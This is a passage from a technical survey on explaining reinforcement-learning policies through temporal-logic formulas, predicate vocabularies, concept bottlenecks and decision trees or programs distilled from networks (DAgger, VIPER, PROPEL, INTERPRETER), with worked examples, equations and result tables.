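Here $\pi$ is the policy to be explained, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy trained on the formula, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities in state $s_i$. The weight $w_i$ is largest where $\pi$ puts all its probability on one action and zero where it gives every action equal probability. A loose formula should score badly, because a policy trained on it need not act like the original.

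Yuasa and colleagues first tested the method on policies they had trained on a known formula. Two of ten searches recovered that formula in a grid version of capture-the-flag, and three of eight did in a parking task. The recovered formulas also had the best scores, so the final answers were correct. But each successful capture-the-flag search examined between 52 and 65 of the 640 possible formulas and trained three policies per formula, for a total of more than 150 training runs.

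The harder test was a robot trained on an ordinary reward, for which no formula was exactly right. In the best formula, the "eventually" part requires the robot to be at the goal or clear of the vase at some moment, and the "globally" part requires it to stay out of hazards. Yuasa and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the robot reached the goal only about 60% of the time and sometimes hit the vase. But a robot that starts clear of the vase satisfies the "eventually" part without moving, so that part gives almost no information about its task. The second-best formula requires only that the robot is away from the goal at some moment and is never in a hazard while touching the vase. The two formulas had divergences of 0.00030501 and 0.00030504, so the method barely distinguished a formula with a useful constraint from one that requires almost nothing.

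### Learning a formula from recorded runs

A later system, TLNet, avoids the repeated training (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2025, *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*). It learns a formula that separates 500 recorded runs of the trained policy from 500 runs of a policy that moves at random. TLNet is a neural network whose weights are also the importance weights of the formula's predicates. It first discards predicates that behave alike in both sets of runs. After training, it repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains until a short formula is left. This takes two to three minutes on average.

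In a navigation task, seven of ten training runs produced the same result, "eventually reach the goal, and always avoid the chaser". The competing methods show that accuracy at separating the runs is a poor measure of an explanation.

| Method | Most frequent formula | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TLNet | Eventually at the goal, and never at the chaser | 97% |
| STONE | Eventually at the goal | 96% |
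| Decision tree | Eventually at the goal, the chaser or a hazard | 98% |

The decision tree's formula has the highest accuracy, but a robot that drives straight into the chaser satisfies it. Removing the safety constraint lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Yuasa and colleagues therefore also score formulas by how short they are, how often separate training runs agree and how few alternatives they allow. Formulas with a clear form score better on these measures, but a short, strict formula can still be wrong.

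The comparison with random movement also limits what TLNet can find, because a constraint helps to separate the two sets only if the comparison policy breaks it. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block past an obstacle, TLNet missed the rule that the gripper must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think the gripper touched it too rarely in the recorded runs. They also tried a comparison policy that takes the trained policy's least likely action. They tested it in only one capture-the-flag scenario and found no significant difference.

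The weights are also somewhat informative. Against an opponent that always goes for the flag, the constraint weighted keeping the opponent off the flag at 0.70 and capturing the other flag at 0.30. Against an opponent that sometimes fights instead, the weights were 0.56 and 0.44. Yuasa and colleagues describe more defensive play in the first case, which matches the higher weight on keeping the opponent off the flag.

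Other systems choose more informative behaviours to contrast or let users ask their own questions about behaviour over time. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns formulas that separate desirable strategies from undesirable ones. The formulas can include probabilities, which suits agents that succeed only some of the time. *A Framework For Understanding And Visualizing Strategies Of RL Agents* clusters recorded StarCraft II battles by their patterns of actions, then finds a formula for each cluster. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, 2023), the user describes a stretch of behaviour through a menu, and the program converts the description into temporal logic and returns matching video clips. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) answers questions about teams of agents using an abstract model whose predicates record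 which agent has completed which task.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can write more natural prose than a template and doesn't need a fixed list of phrases, but its descriptions may be fluent and still false. Yuasa and colleagues object that explanations from language models do not support formal verification, whereas a program can test a temporal-logic formula against any recorded run.

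One solution is to have the language model propose a formula instead of the final text. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) does this with a tool called Janaka. People provide logs of a system's behaviour and explain in ordinary language what the system does. The language model turns these into a temporal-logic formula, and Janaka checks the formula against the logs. In one example, the formula matched neither the logs nor the explanation, but some of its parts were right, including a condition that one of two predicates holds. Janaka kept such parts as templates and used constraint solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of conditions, to build a formula that fitted the logs better. In 12 of 17 case studies, the combination produced better formulas than the language model alone. As with Hayes and Shah's descriptions, checking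 a formula against the logs can show that it is wrong, but not that it holds in situations that never occurred.

Another approach gives the language model a policy that is already readable. *End-to-end Neuro-symbolic Reinforcement Learning With Textual Explanations* trains agents with symbolic policies on nine Atari tasks, then prompts GPT-4 to explain the policies and individual decisions in words. Because the symbolic policy chooses the actions, an expert can compare the text with the rule that the agent follows. But the text is meant for people who find that rule too hard to read, so they cannot make the comparison themselves.

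A program could do part of this for them by translating each sentence back into predicates and counting false positives and false negatives. If a language model wrote that the agent in the four-item task "makes item 4 whenever it is short of ingredients", the translation would be "item 3 or item 4 is missing". That covers six states, but in two of them, 0001 and 0101, the agent makes item 3. The count would reveal the overstatement only if the translation matched what a reader would take the sentence to mean.

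## Where predicates come from and what a missing one hides

Minimised formulas, landmarks and temporal logic all start from a vocabulary of predicates that someone has already chosen. If a policy depends on something that no predicate covers, no formula built from that vocabulary can describe the policy exactly.

### The four-item task with a predicate missing

Suppose nobody defined the predicate "item 4 is held". The remaining predicates cannot separate the two states in each row of this table.

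| Items 2 and 3 | States | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| neither held | 0000, 0001 | make 4, make 3 |
| only 3 held | 0010, 0011 | make 4, make 1 |
| only 2 held | 0100, 0101 | make 4, make 3 |
| both held | 0110, 0111 | make 4, make 1 |

The agent makes item 4 in one state of every row, so the only formula that covers all four of those states is "always". "Item 3 is missing" covers both states where the agent makes item 3, but also two where it makes item 4. "Item 3 is held" has the same problem for item 1. With $c(s)$ for the list of predicate values in state $s$, an exact description exists only if

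$$c(s_1) = c(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s_1) = \pi(s_2)$$

for every pair of states. All four rows break this condition, so a rule that picks one action per row is right in only half of the states. Without the predicate for item 3 instead, the best rule would be right in 75% of states, and without the one for item 2 it would be right in all of them.

Overlapping formulas can therefore mean that the vocabulary lacks a predicate, although a policy that acts at random produces the same overlap. A missing predicate causes overlap only if the recordings include both states where it is true and states where it is false. If the agent gets stuck only once it holds item 2, a vocabulary without item 2 still describes every move recorded from an empty start exactly, which hides the fault.

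### Hand-written predicates, tested by playing

Most predicate vocabularies come from people who know the task. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) tested such a vocabulary without asking an expert to judge the explanations. They reproduced Hayes and Shah's method on CartPole with ten predicates, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is near the middle". From 2,000 runs of a trained DQN agent, they built a policy graph with one node for each combination of predicates that occurred. The predicates state what each node means, so the nodes don't need labelling afterwards as they would in a graph built by clustering. A program then controlled the cart by looking up the current node and taking the agent's most frequent action there.

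In the four-item task, this test can detect that the predicate for item 4 is missing. Without that predicate, an agent that starts with nothing produces a graph with two nodes. When the agent lacks item 3, it makes item 4 half the time and item 3 the other half. When it has item 3, it makes item 4 half the time and item 1 the other half. A player that chooses at random with these probabilities needs an average of two attempts for each of the four required actions, so it finishes in eight steps on average instead of four. A player that always takes the same action at a given node never finishes, because the first node requires two different actions in turn.

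The CartPole graph also failed in a high percentage of runs, with the pole falling or the cart leaving the track. Climent and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to recognise when the cart's motion keeps a leaning pole steady, a situation their predicates missed. They added the predicates "stuck left" and "stuck right" and tested the expanded set on 105 agents.

| Player | Runs completed |
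|---|---|
| Original agents | 78.65% |
| Policy graphs | 78.16% |
| Agent or graph, chosen at random each step | 72.95% |
| Agent or random action, chosen at random each step | 5.54% |

The published definitions do not quite explain this improvement. A leaning pole counts as falling if it is moving away from vertical and as stabilising if it is moving back, so "stuck" applies only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which should almost never happen when velocity is continuous. Perhaps the program also counted small velocities as "stuck", in which case the result came from a different definition than the published one.

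The agents and the graphs also played differently, despite nearly equal success rates. Over the same starting positions, the rank correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues accept that the graph approximates the general strategy but may not explain individual runs precisely.

### Predicates about a partner

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domenech i Vila et al., 2024), a later paper from the same Barcelona group, applied the test to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Its ten predicates, most of which can take several values, record what the agent holds, the state of the pot, the next move towards each kind of object, what the partner holds and the partner's direction. Together they allow 37,324,800 combinations. The group built graphs from 1,500 games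 in each of five kitchens, using four vocabularies with different amounts of information about the partner, and tested the graphs on 500 new random seeds.

In one kitchen, each cook can reach only part of the equipment, so neither can make a soup alone. Graphs for this kitchen scored well only if they included the partner's direction. Graphs for most of the other kitchens didn't need predicates about the partner, although including the partner's direction often made their scores higher or more consistent. So even within one game, a set of predicates that works in one kitchen may omit the most important fact in another.

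The players that always took the most frequent action behaved much like their counterpart in the four-item task. They failed in one kitchen where the cooks must avoid blocking each other, while players that sampled actions from the graph scored almost as well there as the original agents. In two easier kitchens, the players that took the most frequent action outscored the originals. Domenech i Vila and colleagues suggest that these graphs removed noise from the agents' behaviour, but a description that leaves out an agent's mistakes is less faithful. They recommend the sampling version for explanations.

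However, graphs built with the smallest set of predicates gave the highest average likelihood to the original agents' recorded moves, because a coarser description leaves fewer possible next states to predict. An analyst who chose predicates by likelihood alone would therefore tend to drop the facts about the partner needed in one kitchen.

### Concepts learned from labelled examples

It is hard to write a rule for "there is a skull on the left" when the state is an image or the raw memory of a games console. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets people define a concept by example instead. They supply states where the concept is true and states where it is false, and a classifier learns to tell them apart.

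Their system explains why a user's alternative to the agent's plan fails or is worse than the agent's plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the agent might plan to jump over a skull, and the user might ask why it doesn't walk left. The system answers that walking left requires "no skull on the left", which is false here. The system finds such requirements, called preconditions, by experiment.

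1. List the concepts that are absent from the state where the action fails.
2. Sample nearby states by taking random walks from states in the two plans.
3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, discard every listed concept that is absent there.
4. Report a concept that remains. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

Suppose a user of the four-item task asks why an agent that holds only item 3 doesn't make item 1. The candidate requirements are the items the agent lacks, which are 1, 2 and 4. Making item 1 works in state 0011, which lacks items 1 and 2, so the system rules those out and correctly answers that item 4 is required. If the vocabulary has no concept for item 4, no candidates remain and the system reports the gap. But if the vocabulary lacks item 4 and the samples include 0111 but not 0011, item 2 remains, and the system wrongly reports that making item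 1 requires item 2. A missing concept can therefore lead to a false explanation if another concept accompanies it in the samples.

For costs, the system finds the least that an action $a$ can cost when a set of concepts $K$ is true:

$$C_{\min}(K, a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : \text{every concept in } K \text{ is true in } s\,\}$$

An explanation might be that attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left. The system adds up these minimum costs along the user's plan and looks for the smallest sets of concepts that bring the total above the cost of the agent's plan. If even the full vocabulary is not enough, it again reports that concepts are missing.

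### How sure the system is

Classifiers make mistakes, and one mistake can discard the right concept. This happened with some of Sreedharan and colleagues' less accurate classifiers and left the list empty, a false alarm about the vocabulary. The final version therefore keeps a probability for each concept and discards it only when that falls below 0.01. Leaving classifier errors aside, let $q$ be the probability that a concept is a precondition and $p$ the share of all states where it is true. Each time the action works in a state where the concept is true, the probability becomes

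$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p\,(1-q)}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, since a real precondition is always true when the action works, and any other concept is true in those cases with probability $p$. If $q$ starts at 0.5, seeing the action work five times with the concept true raises $q$ to 0.97 if the concept is true in half of all states, but only to 0.51 if it is true in 99% of them.

"No skull on the left" is true almost everywhere, and the system's confidence was indeed only about 0.5 for the three preconditions on the game's first screen, compared with 0.86 for a precondition on the fourth. All four answers were correct, and on the first screen the system had ruled out every other listed concept. Its confidence could still be low because the formula scores each concept separately and allows for the possibility that none of the listed concepts is the answer.

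Sreedharan and colleagues made two variants of Sokoban, one with a switch that affects pushing and one with costly squares. They took the concepts from people who had played the game. Six players proposed 25 usable concepts for the first variant, and the researchers kept 18. Seven players proposed 38 for the second, and the researchers kept 32. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the right precondition or cost in every case. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote the concepts themselves and made sure they covered the failures in question. The tests therefore show that the system can find the right concept when it is available, but not how reliably it detects that one is missing.

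People also found the explanations useful. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action failed. In another study, participants played the switch variant themselves and received an explanation after each invalid move. Those who received preconditions finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who received saliency maps. This shows that the concepts helped people learn the rules of the game, which is different from learning how an agent plays it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and warn that users may trust it too much if it does not.

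### Concept bottlenecks and the Pong agent

Instead of describing a finished network with human concepts, researchers can force a new agent to use them. A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two parts:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The function $g$ turns the state into named concepts, and $f$ chooses an action from those concepts alone.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use several bottlenecks in succession. Their agents start from a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these, and the researchers then copy the network into a decision tree. In nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better. The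 object lists were read from the game's memory, so they had almost no errors. Networks trained on lists with added errors still played comparably in every game except Kangaroo.

The decision tree for Pong exposed a flaw. It moved the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal, since the ball flickers on screen.

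Delfosse and colleagues tested this by hiding the opponent while it kept playing. Both the concept agent and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. The concept agent's tree shows the reason directly, but the deep agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle is only inferred from their collapse, and the unfamiliar screen could also have contributed. The deep agents' saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they didn't reveal the problem. A new agent trained with the opponent removed from its list of objects could play both versions.

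The vocabulary exposed the flaw only because it included the opponent's paddle. If an analyst had described the original agent using only predicates about the ball and the agent's own paddle, "It moves towards the height of the ball" would have matched most of its moves in ordinary games, with little overlap to indicate that a predicate was missing.

Another experiment by Delfosse and colleagues shows that a missing concept hurts a readable policy more than a neural network. Without the computed relations, neural network versions of the agents did significantly worse in only one of the nine games, but the decision trees did worse in six. A tree that tests one feature at a time can't easily compute a distance from two positions, as a network can. The agents' vocabulary also lacks a concept for maze layout, which Ms. Pac-Man requires.

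Bottleneck agents that learn concepts from images need labels, and the usual training method needs one for every state the agent meets. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to at most 500 labelled states in three tasks and 5,000 in two harder ones, with no loss of performance. The method alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labelled states continue to reflect the agent's behaviour as it changes. It trains several concept classifiers and selects the states on which they disagree most for labelling. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could replace the human labeller in some tasks but not others. For this reason, *CDE* (2025) treats such a model's outputs as noisy labels. It also uses the outlines of objects as concepts, so nobody has to define a new list for each task.

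### Vocabularies proposed by language models

Language models can also choose the concepts. The system in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks a model 50 times which features matter in a task and keeps the most common answer. For a skiing game, the features include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. A model then writes code to extract these features from the image, and a small network learns to imitate the code while running about 20,000 times faster. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs came close to the scores of an ordinary image-based agent in three tasks. People can read each feature's name, but its value comes from a network imitating code that interprets a segmented image. An error in the segmentation, the code or the network could make the value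 wrong without changing the name. The paper does not test whether people understand the trees.

A name such as "left of" also needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, ask a language model for a general definition and then let the agent adjust it. Each predicate is a small neural network that takes in the relative position of two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The training loss is

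$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - \gamma_{\text{CA}}\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c_{\text{CA}}\, L_{\text{CA}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and $L_{\text{CA}}$ measures how far the predicate has moved from the language model's definition. The weight $c_{\text{CA}}$ sets how much $L_{\text{CA}}$ counts, and $\gamma_{\text{CA}}$ sets how fast its influence fades over the $T$ training steps. Without $L_{\text{CA}}$, "left" and "right" could swap meanings, since the reward depends only on the agent's actions.

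The table shows average scores in simplified games without enemies, where logical rules alone chose the actions.

| Definition of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o's, adjusted in training | 3,540 | 874 |
| Claude's, adjusted in training | 3,625 | 981 |

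In Kangaroo, agents reached the goal more often as the predicates moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of the new meanings are what a player would want, such as "left of the ladder and on the same platform". Others are wrong. In some runs, usually those that gave the original definition too little weight, "left of the ladder" was also true near an unrelated ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" favoured the top platform, where the reward is high. Anyone who read the rule "go right if left of a ladder" would misunderstand those agents. In the full games, an ordinary neural network also helps choose the actions, so the rules explain only part of the policy.

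### Whether human concepts fit the network

Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an AI system should explain its decisions in its users' terms, whatever representation it uses internally. Their participants' faster learning supports this, as does the Pong finding, because people recognised the flaw as soon as they saw which named feature the tree tested. Human concepts also sometimes appear in networks that nobody trained to have them. Jaderberg and colleagues found many by probing their Capture the Flag agents, and Bush and colleagues changed their Sokoban agent's route by editing its plans.

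A human vocabulary may impose concepts that the network doesn't have. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations in a user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already believes. The ten CartPole predicates left out a distinction that the agent appeared to use, and the adjusted predicates in Kangaroo show that the distinctions that earn reward can differ from those a familiar word suggests. Concept bottlenecks avoid this mismatch only by replacing the agent. The Pong agent trained without the opponent's paddle wins with steep shots that are hard to return, but this doesn't show how the original network chose its moves.

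Much of this disagreement depends on whether the claim is about the agent's behavior or its reasoning. "It moves towards the ball" can predict the Pong agent's behavior well in ordinary games even if its decisions don't depend on the ball. But it is false as an account of the agent's reasoning, and it predicts behavior badly once the opponent is hidden. When two predicates are almost always true together, recordings of ordinary play can't show which one the agent follows, so researchers have to change the game to separate them.

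The case for human vocabularies also depends on people understanding the result. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, notes that researchers rarely test this with people and usually assume that concepts are easy to perceive. Domenech i Vila and colleagues queried one of their graphs to learn why an Overcooked agent carrying a dish had not moved up. The query returned similar states in which the agent does move up, with every predicate spelled out, but the researchers still could not tell why the agent had gone left.

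## Decision trees and programs copied from a trained network

A decision tree arranges predicates into a rule that a computer can run, so a tree copied from a trained network can also act in the network's place. Of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that copy a policy into a readable form, 17 use decision trees and five use programs. In the four-item task, a perfect copy is a tree with two tests and three leaves, or five nodes in all. As a program it reads:

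```python
if not holds_item_4:
    return "make 4"
if not holds_item_3:
    return "make 3"
return "make 1"
```

### Why plain copying fails

The obvious way to copy a network, the "teacher", is to fit a tree to recordings of its play. This works badly because the tree's own mistakes change which states come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how the errors add up. Suppose a copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the teacher visits. Over $T$ steps, the chance that it goes wrong at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After that it may be in states that no recording covers, where it can be wrong for all the remaining steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach

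$$T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

With one error per thousand states and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

This happened in a kart-racing game with a human teacher. Recording more laps did not reduce how often the copy fell off the track, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against one.

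Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. Record the teacher and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best copy.

With one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Step 3 is tedious for a human teacher but easy for a network, which can output an action for any state.

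Ross and colleagues proved that the best copy $\hat\pi$ costs at most

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any allowed copy achieves on the states collected over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. In the four-item task it is 4, the cost of making item 2 with both ingredients in hand.

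DAgger records the teacher's action in each state the copy visits, but a copy that is too small can't reproduce all of those actions. Suppose a tree for the four-item task may contain only one test. It can check for item 4 and make it if it is missing. The other leaf then has to cover both state 0001, where the teacher makes item 3, and state 0011, where the teacher makes item 1. If that leaf's action is "make 3", the copy gets stuck in 0011. Most of the new recordings are then of 0011, so the next tree chooses "make 1" and gets stuck in 0001. Further rounds can't help, because the task needs three actions and the tree has only two leaves.

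### VIPER: spending the tests where mistakes are costly

If a tree must make some mistakes, it should make cheap ones. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this idea into VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When the teacher always takes its best action, this weight equals the gap between the best and worst action values, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips. In the four-item task, the weights are therefore 4 for state 0011 and 1 for each of the other seven states.

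VIPER follows DAgger with one extra step. In each round, it adds the newly labelled states to the dataset, then draws a new training set from it, picking states in proportion to their weights. If the dataset holds each of the eight states once, 0011 makes up 4/11 of the draws instead of 1/8. The standard CART algorithm then grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the actions. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. This weighting removes the factor $u$ from the guarantee above, but only for copies with a convex training loss. Trees don't have a convex loss, so for them the method is a heuristic.

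The weight is based on the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the tree makes. In the one-test tree, the weights push the shared leaf towards "make 1" to avoid a mistake in 0011. But the alternative, "make 3", adds one step in 0011, the same as trying to make item 1 adds in 0001.

An example in Bastani and colleagues' proofs has the same problem. A teacher walks left along a corridor and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. A copy that always walks right agrees almost nowhere, but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. The first copy does better if we count mistakes, but worse if we add up the reward lost by each choice. VIPER's weights don't reverse the first ranking, because they are all the same: stepping down in the wrong place ends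 the episode with nothing, so the worst action loses the same amount of reward all along the corridor. This doesn't matter to someone who wants an explanation, since the copy that walks right describes the opposite of what the teacher does.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
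| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, a perfect score of 21 required a tree with 769 nodes when trained with VIPER and 7,967 when trained with plain DAgger. A score of 20 required 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger, so most of the nodes in VIPER's larger tree were needed only for the last point.

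Later evidence for the weighting is mixed. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that it made no difference on average in Atari Pong for trees of a given size. They suggest this may be because they used richer tests, or because they limited the number of leaves rather than the depth. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tuned VIPER for four tasks and got the best results with the weighting on two and without it on the other two.

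Methods that share the name also use different weights. Many teachers output action probabilities but no action values, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as $Q$. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the margin between the teacher's two highest action scores. If the scores are action values, that margin is 1 in every state of the four-item task, so every state would have the same weight.

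### Proving things about a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. In their simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, so "the ball always comes back up" can be written as linear inequalities. A constraint solver then searches for a starting position from which the ball doesn't come back up.

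The solver found a failure in a tree that had scored perfectly. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss. Adding one node at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

For CartPole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They couldn't prove that the cart and pole settle at a resting point, because neither the tree nor the network achieves that. They could prove it only for a tree copied from a different teacher, a classical controller with stability guarantees.

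In Atari Pong the equations of motion were unavailable, so they checked how much a state's numbers can change before the policy chooses a different action. The check took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network with the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### Programs that fit a sketch

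A tree that outputs fixed actions is awkward for a task such as steering, where the action is a number that should vary smoothly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) use a small programming language instead. A program receives the history of each sensor and can read a past value, combine the last few values, do arithmetic and branch on conditions.

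Far too many programs are possible to search them all, so a person supplies a sketch, which fixes the program's general form and leaves gaps. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allows nested "if" statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller, the workhorse of industrial control, reacts to the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search has to fill in the conditions, the sensors and the constants. One program it found for the accelerator is

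$$a_t = 3.97\,(r - x_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=t-4}^{t}(r - x_i) + 48.79\,(x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the engine speed at step $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target $r$ is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses two of the 29 sensors, and a reader can tell that the car eases off slightly when it is off centre.

Searching directly for programs with a high reward works poorly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore train a network first and look for a program $e$ whose outputs stay close to those of the network $e_N$:

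$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h)\rVert$$

Here $H$ is a set of recorded histories. In each round, the current program drives a lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken at every moment, and the results are added to $H$. This is imitation by DAgger, as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) notes. The search then lists programs with a structure similar to the current one, shorter ones first, fits their constants, and keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's. The rounds end when the reward no longer improves.

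| Controller | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without new histories | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

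The failures without new histories confirm that plain copying isn't enough. The sketch matters just as much, so a large part of the answer came from a person who already knew that PID controllers suit cars. On the easier track, branching gained only 0.04 seconds, so the condition about the centre line adds almost nothing to the program's speed there.

The program also copies the network only loosely. It was 13% slower on one track and 45% slower on the other, and its steering varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.60 on CG-Speedway-1. Smoother steering is an advantage for driving, as Verma and colleagues say, but it means that someone using the program to understand the network would miss the network's abrupt steering.

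### PROPEL: improving the program as well as copying

A network trained without regard to readability may have no good short copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss in performance the "distillation gap". Their method, PROPEL, reduces it by alternating between two steps. The first adds a neural network $f$ to the current program $\pi$ and trains only the network:

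$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the combined policy close to the program. The second step, called projection, uses DAgger to find a new program that imitates $h$. In each round, $h$ is only slightly better than the last program, so it is easier to imitate than a network trained on its own.

They tested it in TORCS with 25 random seeds per track. The table gives median lap times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed.

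| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 312.92 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| Neural network | 78.82 (24%) | 101.06 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Program copied by the 2018 method | 108.25 (24%) | 163.25 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Tree copied by VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 110.57 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 93.67 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 256.59 (16%) |
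| PROPEL tree | 78.33 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 236.01 (36%) |

The one-off copies crashed exactly as often as the networks they came from. PROPEL crashed much less, partly because it started from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. When it started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

PROPEL's final program is a readable controller to use in its own right, not an explanation of a network. The networks are temporary aids to the search for that program, and each one exists only in combination with an earlier program.

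### INTERPRETER: trees as editable Python

INTERPRETER, which Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as Python. It first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining features, so that one test can check whether the ball is above the paddle. An ordinary tree can only approximate that comparison with a series of single-feature tests. After several rounds of DAgger or VIPER's variant of it, INTERPRETER converts the best tree into "if" and "else" statements and merges redundant branches.

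The process takes a few minutes. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games, and no tree came close to matching its network without the differences. In simulated robotics, the programs matched the networks for two robots but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

The advantage of a Python program is that people can edit it. Neither the Seaquest network nor its copy brought rescued divers to the surface, because the game doesn't reward each rescue. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up whenever a diver is present. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's paddle height, the same shortcut that concept bottlenecks had exposed. Replacing it with the ball's height kept the score in the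 normal game and prevented the usual collapse against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. In Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network, but two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better together than one of 64.

These edits repaired the programs and left the networks as they were. They are useful only to someone who then runs the program.

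### Extraction methods of 2025 and 2026

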